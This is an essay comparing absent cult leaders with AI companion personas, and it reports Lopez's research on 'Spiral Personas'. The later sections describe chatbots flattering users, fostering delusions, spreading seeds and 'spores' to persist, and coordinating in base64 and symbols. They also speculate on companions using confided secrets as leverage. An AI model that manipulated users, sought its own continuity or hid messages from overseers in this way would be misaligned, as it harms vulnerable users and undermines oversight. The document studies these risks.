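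He also differed from Wolfe in using his own name, going to his managers first and then telling as many people as he could. The Guardian's Office needed its agents to keep quiet for years, so it gave them code names and cover stories. An employee who believes that a company is mistreating a conscious being has good reason to speak out, and is therefore more likely to embarrass the company than to spy on it. To keep such an employee quiet, a persona would have to persuade them that publicity would endanger the persona.

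## Can a leader direct followers without being present?

Jane Kember directed burglaries in Washington from a manor house in Sussex, and L. Ron Hubbard was on a ship when that campaign began. Rajneesh, by contrast, lived among his followers even during his public silence. An AI persona is never physically present, so its closest human counterparts are leaders who governed mostly by text.

### Hubbard's telexes and messengers

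Hubbard went to sea in 1967 with followers who became the Sea Organization, or Sea Org. Its members adopted naval ranks and signed a billion-year pledge of service. He ran Scientology from the ship until 1975, sending policy letters, which staff treated as standing rules, and telexes about daily business. Staff also had to report weekly figures for their work, such as books sold or hours of counselling delivered, so he could see from a distance whose numbers had fallen.

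On board, Hubbard sent orders through children. The first four Commodore's Messengers, appointed in 1968, were girls of 11 to 13, one of them his daughter. They checked that managers were following his policies and learned to deliver a message in his exact tone. Tonja Burden, a former messenger, recalled drills in which recruits repeated a message in the tone they had heard and practised salutes. Hubbard also had crew members nearby to punish failure. They threw offenders overboard, and in 1974 he created the Rehabilitation Project Force, which critics describe as a work prison and the church describes as a voluntary programme of spiritual recovery.

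His followers infiltrated government offices for him while he was at a distance. In 1975 they also bought a large hotel in Clearwater, Florida, as a land base, without telling the town who the buyer was.

In 1980 Hubbard disappeared altogether, with a married couple, Pat and Annie Broeker. They travelled around California in a motorhome and later settled on a ranch, where he died in January 1986. Church managers were not allowed to visit. David Miscavige took his orders from Pat Broeker, who answered only to Hubbard.

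### Berg's letters

David Berg, a Californian preacher, founded the Children of God in 1968. He withdrew from most of his followers in the early 1970s and led them through "Mo Letters", named after the title he had taken, Moses David. He produced nearly 3,000 before he died in 1994. Karen Zerby, a trained stenographer who became his partner and successor, helped him prepare them. The group printed the letters and posted them to communal homes around the world. Members sold some on the street, while others were for members or leaders only. The homes sent back regular reports and a share of their income.

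From about 1974 Berg told female members to win converts and donations by offering sex to men outside the group, a practice he called "flirty fishing". The group defended it as a way of bearing witness to people who would not otherwise listen. By some counts, members approached more than 200,000 men in this way. The group gave up the practice in 1987, reportedly because of AIDS. In a British custody case that ended in 1995, the judge found that members had sexually abused children on a wide scale and held Berg responsible because of his writings.

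Few of the people who acted on these letters had ever met Berg. But they lived with other members who had read the same letters, so nobody had to obey him on their own.

### Q

"Q" was an anonymous poster, or posters, who first appeared on the message board 4chan in October 2017. Q claimed to be an insider with high security clearance and described a secret war between Donald Trump and a ring of child abusers in the American elite. By December 2020, Q had written nearly 5,000 posts. Volunteers copied them to searchable websites, and YouTube hosts interpreted them. Q had no membership list, received no reports and could not punish anyone.

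Q rarely gave a plain instruction. One exception came in June 2020, when Q posted an oath and supporters, including Trump's former national security adviser Michael Flynn, filmed themselves taking it. More often, people inferred from the story what they should do. In June 2018, although no post had told him to go there, Matthew Wright blocked a bridge near the Hoover Dam with an armoured vehicle and demanded the release of a government report that believers thought officials were hiding. He pleaded guilty to making a terrorist threat and was sentenced to nearly eight years. QAnon believers were also part of the crowd that stormed the United States Capitol in January 2021.

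### What distance does to the leader's image

People who know each other only through text tend to idealise each other. Joseph Walther, a communication researcher, argued in the 1990s that this happens because the writer chooses what to show and the reader imagines the rest. The meditation teacher Michael Taft says that students who never meet him can go on idealising him, while those who get close to him see an ordinary person. He says he has sworn or picked his nose to help them see this sooner.

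By contrast, the group's publications often drew Berg as a lion, and most readers did not know what he looked like. Women in his family later accused him of sexual abuse, but members in distant homes could not have seen how he lived. Followers knew even less about Q, an anonymous writer with no known face or past that could disappoint them.

But distance alone cannot explain the devotion. Lofland and Stark's converts also needed daily contact with committed members. Sea Org members and Berg's disciples had that contact with one another, and many QAnon believers had a weaker version of it online. Followers may go on imagining an absent leader as perfect while other followers keep them committed.

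When a leader is absent, it is also hard to know who is speaking. In 1982 Hubbard's estranged son asked a California court to transfer control of the estate, arguing that his father was dead or incompetent. Hubbard had to answer with a signed declaration bearing his fingerprints. After Hubbard died, an order in his name promoted the Broekers to a new rank of "Loyal Officer". The church later cancelled the order, which Miscavige reportedly called a forgery. Q used a code generated from a password to prove identity, but outsiders guessed the password more than once.

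Interpreters cause a different problem when they say or do things the leader has not approved. Some QAnon believers decided that John F. Kennedy Jr., who died in a plane crash in 1999, was alive and would return. Q had denied this in a one-word answer in 2018, but hundreds of people gathered in Dallas in November 2021 to greet Kennedy. Berg had more power over his interpreters but still did not always know what they were doing. In 1978 he dismissed about 300 of his own leaders after lower-ranking members complained that they were abusing their authority, and amid disagreement over flirty fishing.

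### Milgram's telephone

The best-known experiments on obedience included a test of how distance affects it. At Yale in 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with a study of memory. Each had to give a "learner" an electric shock for every mistake, raising the voltage one step at a time to 450 volts. The learner was an actor, and the shocks were fake. Milgram varied the arrangement 23 times. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) collects the results, some of which are below.

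| Arrangement | People who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room, learner's cries audible through the wall | 25 of 40 |
| The same, but the learner mentions heart trouble | 26 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves a telephone number | 9 of 40 |
| Two fellow "teachers" refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |
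| Someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 |

In one version of Milgram's experiment, the experimenter gave his orders by phone, and nine people obeyed. Milgram reports that several others told the experimenter they were raising the voltage while they kept giving the weakest shock. They found it easier to lie to him than to refuse, and he had no way to catch them.

Haslam and colleagues then pooled 740 participants from 21 of the arrangements. When the experimenter was absent, 33 per cent went to the full 450 volts, compared with 46 per cent when he stayed, and the effect remained after they allowed for other differences. The comparison is slightly confounded, because in two of the four "absent" versions another supposed volunteer took over as the authority. A clear order mattered more than distance. Only 12 per cent reached 450 volts without an explicit direction to increase the shocks,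 compared with 49 per cent with one.

Wright had no explicit direction on the bridge either, and neither did most of the people who worked towards Hitler in Kershaw's account. But Milgram's volunteers had answered an advertisement and had no stake in the memory study. Believers already have a cause, and they can work out from it what to do next when the leader hasn't told them.

One explanation for why the experimenter's presence in the room mattered is embarrassment. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, cite a comparison of Milgram's conditions according to how a person could stop. An average of 55 per cent of participants completed the shocks in conditions where stopping required an open clash with the experimenter, compared with 11 per cent where it didn't. Somebody who receives an order by letter can disobey it without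 such a clash.

### Do people follow the cause?

Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher argue in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* that people do not obey blindly. They draw on their own prison experiment for the BBC, in which men assigned to be guards or prisoners acted for their group only as far as they identified with it. They think Milgram's participants continued because they identified with science and saw the experimenter as its representative, which they call engaged followership. If they are right, an absent leader loses less influence than the telephone result suggests, because followers who identify with a cause can act for it without supervision.

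The evidence for this is mixed. In *Shock Treatment*, present-day observers read descriptions of Milgram's conditions and estimated how far each would make them identify with the experimenter. Their estimates closely tracked the obedience Milgram had recorded, but he never measured identification himself. Grzyb and Dolinski point out that the observers expected people in the heart-trouble version to identify more with the learner, yet obedience there was among the highest in the series.

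Direct tests have not settled the question. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) used an online version of Milgram's task, which resembles a remote leader's situation better than a laboratory does. In its first two studies, people completed more trials when they thought they were advancing neuroscience rather than social science, but the third study did not find this effect. In *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms* (Le and Caspar, 2026), participants gave real, mildly painful shocks, and those who identified strongly with the experimenter refused no less often than the others.

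Milgram's data have problems too. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 interviews recorded just after the sessions and, according to the British Psychological Society, found little sign of engaged followership and a great deal of doubt that anyone had been seriously hurt. Gina Perry's analysis, described in PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments casts doubts on his claims*, found that participants who believed the pain was real were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter. The obedience rate of about 65 per cent therefore probably overstates how many people would obey to the end if they believed they were hurting someone.

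The session tapes also weaken the idea that people were serving science. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's study of 136 recordings. None of the fully obedient participants followed the memory test's procedure throughout. They broke its rules in 48 per cent of their shock sequences, compared with 31 per cent for those who eventually quit. Many obedient people read the next question over the learner's screams, when he could not have heard it. Kaposi and Sumeghy suspect that the silent experimenter was coercing them, although stress could produce the same mistakes.

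The difference between 25 people and 9 is too large to be due to chance. Doubts about whether the shocks were real do not obviously explain it, unless people doubted more once the experimenter had left. The difference between the recording and the telephone is small enough to be due to chance.

### Orders and opinions from machines

In most experiments with machines, researchers have asked much less of participants than Milgram did. The most recent, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), measured agreement rather than obedience. In it, 165 people in Russia answered moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some participants first heard other people on a video call, all actors, give the same unpopular answer. Others heard a synthetic voice that they believed was an autonomous AI system, though a researcher was playing recordings.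 The voice influenced people about as much as the human majority did when it added a sentence or two of moral reasoning, but less when it gave only its answer. The average distance from the reference answers was 1.12 for the humans, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.56 for the AI without reasons, with lower scores meaning more conformity.

The paper's explanation of this score is confusing because it treats closeness to the reference answers as conformity, even though those answers came from people whom nobody had tried to influence. The participants were also only giving opinions about imaginary cases. Still, they apparently took a voice with no body and no standing in the group seriously after only a short argument.

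*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing obedience. Sixty people practised spotting military vehicles in blurry radar images. Whenever they tried to move on, a coach told them to keep practising, using four prompts modelled on Milgram's. The coach was a woman, a small humanoid robot or a modified robot vacuum cleaner, and was either in the room or on live video. People kept going for about 22 minutes with the human coach but under 10 with either robot. They averaged nearly 16 minutes with a coach in the room and just under 12 with one on video. This difference was at the edge of statistical significance, and it disappeared when the researchers counted images instead of time.

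Not being human therefore reduced a machine's authority more than appearing on a screen did. Haring and colleagues got broadly similar results from 91 Air Force Academy cadets, who live under a chain of command, though they did not repeat the video comparison. They also cite two earlier studies. In one, people kept renaming computer files by hand because a robot experimenter asked them to. In the other, people were more willing to carry out a robot's odd request when the robot was physically present.

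Practicing a dull task for ten more minutes is much less serious than committing a crime. The participants had also only just encountered the machine. None of these studies tested people who had confided in a chatbot for months, and they might respond to it more as people responded to the human coach.

### A correspondent who answers at once

Berg wrote one letter for thousands of homes. A reader who was unsure how to apply it, or whether to follow it, had to ask somebody else or wait. An AI companion can answer the same doubt within seconds and fit the answer to the user's marriage or job. It can also break a task into steps and give an explicit direction at each one. Milgram's volunteers did little without a clear order, so giving these explicit directions is probably an AI companion's greatest advantage over a letter.

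An AI companion is in a much weaker position when the user says a task is "done". Like the experimenter on the telephone, it has only the user's report, and a user who didn't want to disappoint it could lie. Hubbard had messengers and weekly figures, and Berg could compare what a home reported with the money it sent. A companion could ask for a photograph or a receipt. Some AI systems can now read a user's email or operate a computer. A companion with that access could check some claims, but it could not see what happened in a car park unless the user showed it.

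Checking whether followers have complied also does little unless there is some consequence for failing to. A user who dreads disappointing an AI companion may comply, as Milgram's volunteers did to avoid a scene, but the user can close the app more easily than a volunteer could walk out on the experimenter.

Unlike Berg, an AI companion has no private life for a former member of the household to expose, which helps protect its image. But its user sees more of the persona than most disciples saw of Berg. Berg could revise a letter before anyone read it, while a chatbot's user reads page after page as it is produced, and some of it will be forgetful or plainly wrong.

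A chatbot's orders would be easier to forge than Hubbard's were. Anyone who got into the account, or changed the hidden instructions that shape the persona, could give orders in its familiar voice. The user might notice an odd tone but could not use fingerprints to check whether the orders were genuine.

### What still needs a body

A chatbot can talk about holding hands or having sex but can't do either. Physical absence was less of an obstacle for a human leader such as Berg, who had followers use sex to recruit strangers he would never meet. A companion chatbot could do the same only by persuading a user to seek out another person.

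Q's posts show that text can help bring a crowd together, though it cannot supply the shared exaltation that Durkheim described. An AI companion could send its user to a rally someone else had organised. To gather a crowd by itself, the companion or the company behind it would have to give many users the same date and place.

Physical threat is the hardest to replace. Hubbard could write a punishment into policy because crew members on deck would carry it out, and members of Berg's communal homes risked losing their housing if they refused. An AI companion can threaten to withdraw its affection or reveal a secret, but it cannot bar a door, and a user who lives alone has nobody in the house who would do it for the companion.

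## Can users of AI personas form a following?

Human leaders could rely on a group as well as on each follower's devotion. Members divided the work, so the follower who drove a poisoner around The Dalles did not have to know why. They pooled money; the converts Lofland and Stark studied paid their wages into a common fund. They also monitored one another, using hidden microphones at Rajneeshpuram. A member who wondered whether the belief was mad could see sensible people around them who held it. Anyone who left risked losing their home and most of their friends.

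A person alone with a chatbot has none of these five things. A commentary on worldecology.info (2026) argues that chatbots are breaking up the communities in which people work out what to believe, but some users have sought each other out.

### Lopez's search of Reddit

The software engineer Adele Lopez described the best-known of these users in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, published on the forum LessWrong in September 2025. She looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and a few other websites to find out what chatbots were doing with users who had apparently become psychotic. She recorded the cases by hand because she thought an AI assistant might sabotage the work.

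Lopez found many more users posting on behalf of chatbot personas than users with psychosis. These personas, which she calls Spiral Personas, claimed to be self-aware and kept returning to the image of a spiral. Their quasi-religious ideas, in which "the Spiral" stands for such things as AI unity and self-awareness, are known as Spiralism. She found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, mostly among users of GPT-4o. She suspects that an update OpenAI made to the model on 27 March caused the rise.

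Lopez's typical case begins with an "awakening", in which someone with an ordinary Reddit account announces that ChatGPT has woken up or that an entity has emerged in their conversations. Some of these users had started with a "seed", a prompt that another user had written to bring out such a persona. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half worked.

Next the user introduces the persona to other people, writing a few lines before the persona's long manifesto about its existence. Users call themselves and their persona a dyad and often sign posts with both names. They post less about their earlier interests, and the persona writes most of the account's comments.

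In the third stage the dyad takes on a project. Some dyads write and test new seeds. Others make "spores", files that define a persona so that it can reappear in a new conversation or on another company's model. Many set up a Reddit forum, a Discord server or a website. They also campaign for AI rights and publish manifestos, partly hoping that AI companies will train future models on them. One "AI Bill of Rights" listed ten rights, including memory, refusal and sanctuary.

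The hope of reaching future models has some basis. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) recounts how academics invented an eye condition in 2024 and posted two obviously fake papers about it, and chatbots then told users it was real. But a false claim is much easier to pass on than a persona.

In the most extreme cases, users stopped writing for themselves and only carried messages between chatbots. One user commented, "We are being used as copy and paste bots". Some of these messages were entirely in symbols. Lopez asked several models to translate one, and their translations agreed only on vague themes such as cycles and community, so the symbols would be a poor way to coordinate.

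Another exchange was in base64, a standard encoding that computers can easily decode but most people can't read. Lopez decoded it and published extracts in *Parasitic AI*, an update dated March 2026 for CivAI, a non-profit that educates the public about AI. The personas had agreed to prohibit lethal force. They had also drawn up a publicity schedule of three posts a day on X, and a list of roles for recruits, such as "Glyph Seeder" and "Continuity Scribe". A recruit's first task was to paste a seed into several AI systems and report back. The plan resembles the Guardian's Office, with its named posts and numbered targets, but Lopez does not report that anyone filled the roles.

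### How far one observer can see

Lopez worked alone and saw only what people chose to post. She lists heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as strong predictors, but she had no comparison group, and people who mention these on Reddit may differ from those who don't. She also acknowledges that the cases followed a less orderly sequence than her account describes.

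She later estimated that there were about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, a number that TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) calls uncertain. That would be roughly one for every 70,000 weekly ChatGPT users that summer. Nobody knows how many other people had similar conversations and kept them private.

Lopez's two articles also differ on how often users acted. In the first, she calls the project stage "a very consistent development". In the second, she says it occurred in about 30 per cent of cases. She thinks that is high considering the effort involved, and it probably is. But it means most of these users only talked about their AI, even in a sample of people who posted publicly.

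Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of CivAI, independently noticed the same basic pattern as Lopez, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul*, a Romanian summary of an investigation by the technology site The Verge. Lopez also asked each of several versions of GPT-4o the same question ten times, and references to spirals increased about tenfold from the earlier versions to the later ones.

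### Friend, parasite or foe

Lopez offers three readings of the personas and doesn't treat them as mutually exclusive. They may be friends that want company, rights and some continuity between conversations, but have few ways of getting them. They may be parasites that spread by using people and harm them in the process, mostly by reinforcing false beliefs. Or they may be foes preparing for a later, more capable AI to take over. Parasitism need not be deliberate, as with a tapeworm. Lopez thinks it most likely that the harmful pattern mostly emerged without design, through human-like personas that are not usually malicious themselves.

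Lopez's main evidence for something more deliberate is that people with very different interests ended up posting about the same themes. Most seem to have reached them independently, since some were upset to find "their" insights on other people's accounts. But a shared source in the models would have the same effect. Lopez got Spiralism-like behaviour from Gemma 3 4B, a Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before Spiralism took off, so it could not have learned the behaviour from the manifestos of 2025. A few personas opposed Spiralism, and Lopez thought they were mirroring their users.

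One commenter on her first article objected that it left out what the users believed. The commenter compared this to describing Christianity as a type of text that infects people and makes them build large halls to read it aloud in, without mentioning that Christians do this mainly because they think the text is true. Someone who believes that a conscious being is in trouble will naturally pass on its appeals, and the commenter thought "misguided altruism" was a better name for this than parasitism.

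Lopez agreed that users acted partly out of altruism and curiosity, but she thought many were also moved by "the inflated self-importance the AI seeded and reinforced in them". She added that a host's consent doesn't make a parasite harmless, since an ant infected by a mind-altering fungus might be delighted to spread it.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* gives her reply some support, since it found that encouraging users' sense of grandeur was one of the hallmarks of delusional conversations. However, all its participants had been harmed, so the finding may not apply to milder cases, where the commenter's explanation is simpler. People can also easily have both motives. Lofland and Stark's converts sincerely believed in their cause and that they were helping to save the world.

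### What parasitology predicts

Another essay, *Persona Parasitology*, treats the comparison to biological parasites as a testable hypothesis. It argues that the parasite is the pattern of ideas that passes between people and models, and that the persona is only a symptom. On this view, a persona could be gentle and sincere even if the pattern behind it does great harm.

In biology, a parasite that needs an active host to spread tends to do less damage. A persona in a long private relationship depends on the user coming back, so according to the essay, it should do relatively little harm. A persona that spreads through public posts needs the user to function only long enough to post, and a dramatic breakdown might even attract attention. A manifesto intended for training data no longer depends on its human author once it is online.

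The essay predicts that distinct strains will develop for these routes. Useful behaviour, such as spreading seeds and asking for rights, should persist, while arbitrary decoration such as spirals should give way to other imagery. If AI companies try to suppress the personas, subtler ones should appear within months. Cases of harm should be either very mild or very severe, though the author is less sure of this.

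The author also said that it would count against the theory if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026. *Philosophical vertigo*, published in August 2026, still describes converging themes with the spiral at their centre. So far, then, the evidence goes against the theory, but it is weak because the paper cites Lopez's 2025 work for the spiral's importance instead of making a new count. Strains might also take longer to separate if there were few cases, as the author acknowledged.

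A commenter on the essay thought the personas were more like scam gurus, who use vaguely spiritual talk to get followers to serve the guru's interests. A model trained to hold people's attention could learn to talk this way without having any doctrine. The commenter doubted that a model could yet learn to reshape someone's personality over months, because its training would have to connect what it said in one conversation with the user's behaviour much later. The comparison with a guru also assumes that the persona has interests of its own, which is disputed.

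### After GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 and restored it within days. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. The two withdrawals provide a rough test of how much the following depended on one product.

Lopez noticed activity falling from August 2025. By March 2026 about half of the accounts she tracked had stopped posting about the Spiral, which she attributed to the withdrawal of GPT-4o in August. But the withdrawal cannot explain the whole decline, because users who wanted the model back soon had it, although many suspected that the restored version was weaker. Some people may just have lost interest.

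Posts fell sharply after the final retirement, according to The Verge's investigation, which TechRepublic summarised in August 2026. Lopez said then that about half of her original accounts were still active and devoted to the subject. If that was a new count, the accounts still active in March stayed active after the model was retired, but she may equally have been repeating the March figure. Either way, the following seems to have shrunk but not disappeared, and newer models can still produce similar personas under some conditions.

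Signs that Spiralism became better organised are harder to find. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* quotes *Rolling Stone*'s description of many users "working in tandem" to spread their beliefs on Reddit and Discord. But according to Adevărul's *Chatboții AI și-au creat propria religie*, The Verge later reported that many of the accounts had little or no interaction with anyone, and that some seemed to be written for a single human reader. The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o were organised, but Phonandroid's *ChatGPT a créé une nouvelle religion qui a déjà des adeptes* says it is hard to link them directly to Spiralism.

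The cult researcher Matthew Remski called Spiralism "a shared spiritual hobby with a very powerful and ambivalent agitator" (CultNEWS101, 2025). The psychiatrist Joe Pierre is also reluctant to call it a real religion or sect. According to Dagens PS's *Spiralism*, he thinks each user and chatbot simply lead each other further from reality.

### Belief and work, but little else

These communities are best at reassuring people that their belief is sane. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) sorted posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners into six themes, including mutual support and coping with model updates. Most people with AI partners are not Spiralists, but Spiralist forums can offer the same comfort. One user's persona can also agree that another's is self-aware, which gives members a source of agreement that human groups lacked.

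Members of these forums encounter challenges to their beliefs more easily than residents of Rajneeshpuram did. One user publicly apologized for all their previous claims and wrote that ChatGPT had been inducing psychosis in them. Another had believed for six months that an AI might be conscious, until a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disputed ChatGPT's claims. ChatGPT then said it had been trying to please the user. Lopez points out that this confession may also have been an attempt to please. It still ended the user's belief, and no leader was able to stop the user from consulting the newer model.

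Members also share work, testing seeds and writing guides that help less technical people preserve a persona. Anyone can join in or stop, and nobody assigns tasks, so members do whatever they feel like.

Money has stayed with individuals. Adevărul mentions Patreon subscriptions of between $3 and $11 a month, books at around $20, and a custom chatbot that became a separate service. Other AI-centred movements come a little closer to having shared finances. Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (2025) reports that one AI-generated religion had devotees and a traded crypto token, but buying a token does not put money into a fund that a leader can spend. Robotheism reportedly promised a $300,000 payout for help in converting people, according to Dylan Curious's *AI, Religion, and the Rise of Robotheism*, but the promise does not show that the money existed. None of these accounts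 describes a treasury like the one that helped to build Rajneeshpuram.

The personas may be preventing a chain of command. Lopez told The Verge that the personas urged users to found communities that would guide others to the Spiral, with the user as spiritual leader. A significant number of users started websites, newsletters or forums. But personas that flatter every user this way produce many leaders and hardly any followers. According to one post quoted by Știrile ProTV, everyone posting there was a leader. By contrast, Sheela's department heads could pass orders down because their subordinates did not see themselves as in charge.

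Neither the news reports nor Lopez's articles describe a company or a human organiser directing these communities as a whole.

There are also no reports of members watching one another or punishing those who drift away. When an account goes quiet, other members can't tell whether its owner has given up the belief or now talks to the persona in private. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes a group formed by people whom chatbots have harmed, so those who leave can find company.

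Leaving can still be painful, because a user who thinks the persona is conscious may feel they are abandoning it. To ease this, Lopez invites people who want to end an unhealthy relationship with an AI to send her the persona's files, which she keeps in an archive and hopes one day to run in a community of other personas.

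## How are confessions turned into leverage?

Leverage material is private or damaging information that a group can use to keep a follower obedient or silent. In some high-demand groups, a follower may confess an affair or an old crime to a counsellor in the hope of feeling better, or sign a damaging statement to prove loyalty, and the group keeps the record. Years later, when the follower is thinking of leaving or talking to a reporter, remembering that record can keep them quiet, even if nobody mentions it.

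Disclosures can also give a leader influence without any threat from the leader to reveal them. A leader who knows what a follower longs for or is ashamed of can choose more persuasive words. People who have done something wrong together have a reason to stay together, since each could expose the others. Court records show more clearly that a group held damaging material than which of these effects it had.

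### Scientology's auditing files

In Scientology auditing, an auditor asks a person probing questions, usually while that person is connected to an E-Meter. Johnson (1989) calls the device a crude lie detector in *Wollersheim v. Church of Scientology*, a California appeal judgment. The aim is to find and remove "engrams", painful incidents or feelings that Scientologists believe hold people back and can come from past lives. The church records what people say during auditing and keeps these records in what it calls pre-clear folders.

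In December 1969 Mary Sue Hubbard issued an order on internal security to the intelligence staff of the Guardian's Office. The order, reproduced in Harrington's *Are the Confidential Confessional Folders really Confidential?* (1995), told staff to find infiltrators, double agents and disaffected members, and to prevent any harm they might do "by any and all means". Staff were to make full use of the organisation's files, including "processing files" (processing is another word for auditing), and to collect information on each suspect "for possible use in case of attack".

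The order let intelligence officers use what people had said in counselling, but it does not mention blackmail or publishing anyone's secrets. Harrington, a critic of the church, says that the order authorised blackmail and that the practice was still going on in the 1990s, but he gives no evidence for the later period.

The *Stipulation of Evidence* describes similar work in Washington. From November 1973 Michael Meisner was responsible for dissident Scientologists there, and his duties included obtaining personal information that would stop them "becoming a nuisance". The document does not specify a source for this information, but the 1969 order suggests that auditing files would have been an obvious one.

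In 1984, Los Angeles judge Paul Breckenridge ruled in the Church of Scientology's suit against Gerald Armstrong, a former archivist who had given his own lawyers L. Ron Hubbard's private papers. *Declaration of Gerald Armstrong* (Armstrong, 1995) attaches the decision, in which Breckenridge called the church's practice of searching confidential folders for material to intimidate or harass people "repugnant and outrageous". He wrote that the former members who testified were "still bound by the knowledge" that the church had their confessions. In 1970, a French police inquiry had accused Scientology of "a kind of blackmail" against people who wanted to stop, and Breckenridge thought the evidence before him supported similar conclusions.

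Those former members testified despite the files. Anyone the files did silence would not have been in court, so we can't tell from the case how often they worked. Armstrong collected leverage material of his own. He said he had taken the papers because he feared the church and thought they would protect him. Breckenridge found this reasonable, and Danielson (1991), in *Church of Scientology v. Armstrong*, upheld the judgment. By then Armstrong had signed a settlement that required him to keep silent about Scientology or pay $50,000 for each breach. The settlement was a more open form of pressure than a file because it stated the penalty. Armstrong later argued that the requirement was unenforceable.

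Larry Wollersheim, another former member, sued the church over its treatment of him during and after his membership. The appeal court found substantial evidence that church staff had shared what he said in auditing and used it to plan a campaign against him after he left. The church replied that staff had shared it only as normal practice, to get advice from more experienced Scientologists, but the jury was free to reject this explanation. The jury awarded Wollersheim $30 million, which the appeal court considered excessive and reduced. The court was required to read the evidence in Wollersheim's favour, so its account of the facts is not neutral.

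Johnson's court accepted that auditing was a religious practice, but held that the constitution did not protect misuse of what people said in it. He compared such misuse to a church learning of a stockbroker's insider trading in confession, then revealing it once the man starts criticising the church. Scientology's explanation still matters, because a supervisor who wants to help and one who wants to punish would read the same notes, and an outsider may be unable to tell them apart until someone acts on those notes.

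Wollersheim had other reasons to stay besides his auditing file. He knew that the church retaliated against people who left and charged departing staff for courses they had taken at a discount. After five years, a member could easily owe between $10,000 and $50,000.

### NXIVM's collateral

Scientologists disclosed their secrets as part of a treatment, whereas Keith Raniere's secret society, DOS, asked for damaging material as a condition of joining. Raniere led NXIVM, which Cabranes describes in *United States v. Raniere* as a self-styled executive coaching and self-help organisation. According to the Department of Justice, he created DOS in late 2015 and drew its members from his self-help groups. Recruiters presented it to women as a mentoring group, but the women later discovered they had vowed obedience to "masters" who had pledged obedience to Raniere.

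Recruits had to hand over "collateral". Midpage's *United States v. Raniere* (2022), a summary of the appeal, lists sexual photographs and videos, damaging letters and rights to assets. Prosecutors said some of the letters made false accusations against the women's relatives. Members then did unpaid work for their masters, and some were instructed to have sex with Raniere. One woman, known in court as Nicole, was blindfolded and tied to a table while a third person performed a sexual act on her. Collateral did not guarantee obedience, since another woman, Jay, refused an assignment to seduce Raniere.

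DOS got much of its power by taking collateral before recruits knew what they were joining. A recruit handed it over when she thought she was joining a mentoring group, and by the time she learned what obedience involved, refusing already seemed dangerous. Raniere's lawyers argued that the women had joined willingly and that nobody had released their collateral. But US sex-trafficking law counts a scheme as coercion if it is intended to make someone believe that refusing will lead to serious harm, including harm to reputation, so collateral can be coercive even if it is never released.

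A jury convicted Raniere in 2019 of racketeering, sex trafficking and several conspiracies, including one to commit forced labour. He is serving 120 years in prison. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, has since rejected a further appeal over his post-trial motions.

Women in DOS who recruited others became their masters and took collateral from them. A master who wanted to expose DOS would have had to admit what she had done to other women, so she had another reason to stay silent besides the threat that her own photographs would be released.

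### False confessions in Peoples Temple

Peoples Temple, the church led by Jim Jones, ended in Guyana in November 1978 with the deaths of more than 900 people. Before that, according to former members, leaders had them sign blank sheets of paper and false confessions, including confessions to molesting their own children. Jeannie Mills, who left with her husband in the mid-1970s, described this in a memoir. The couple changed their names, partly because the Temple held legal documents they had signed under the old ones. Most of this evidence comes from former members, and no court examined it as closely as the jury in Raniere's case examined the evidence about DOS.

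In February 1972 Timothy Stoen, the lawyer for Peoples Temple, signed a statement that he had asked Jim Jones to father a child with his wife, Grace. Stoen later said that the statement was untrue and that he had signed it out of loyalty. After the Stoens had both left the Temple and were trying to recover the boy, John Victor, the statement supported Jones's claim to be his father. John Victor died at Jonestown at the age of six, and his paternity is still disputed.

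A false confession can be as useful to a group as a true one, because the group doesn't have to discover a secret and even a follower with nothing to hide can sign. A follower who later denies the confession must explain why they signed it. Signing may also increase commitment, as Kanter's account of sacrifice would predict. However, signing did not keep Stoen silent, and he became one of Jones's most prominent opponents.

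### What people tell chatbots

People confided in chatbots long before today's existed. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the simple conversation program ELIZA, reported that his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. In MIT Technology Review's *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans*, Liesl Yearsley, who ran a chatbot company from 2007 to 2014, recalls users volunteering details of their love lives and even passwords to banking assistants as well as companions. Her account is a recollection without published data, but better-controlled research suggests the same pattern.

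In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, 239 people answered personal questions from an animated interviewer. Some believed a computer was running it, and others believed a person was. Those who thought it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing things and showed more sadness, apparently because they thought nobody was judging them.

Later research on real chatbot conversations found that people also disclose things without meaning to confess. In a 2024 study, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues found identifying details in 48 per cent of translation requests, where users had often pasted in whole documents. They also found conversations about sexual preferences and drug use. However, *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 52 per cent of American teenagers used AI companions at least a few times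 a month, but only about a quarter of the teenagers who used companions said they had shared personal or private information with them.

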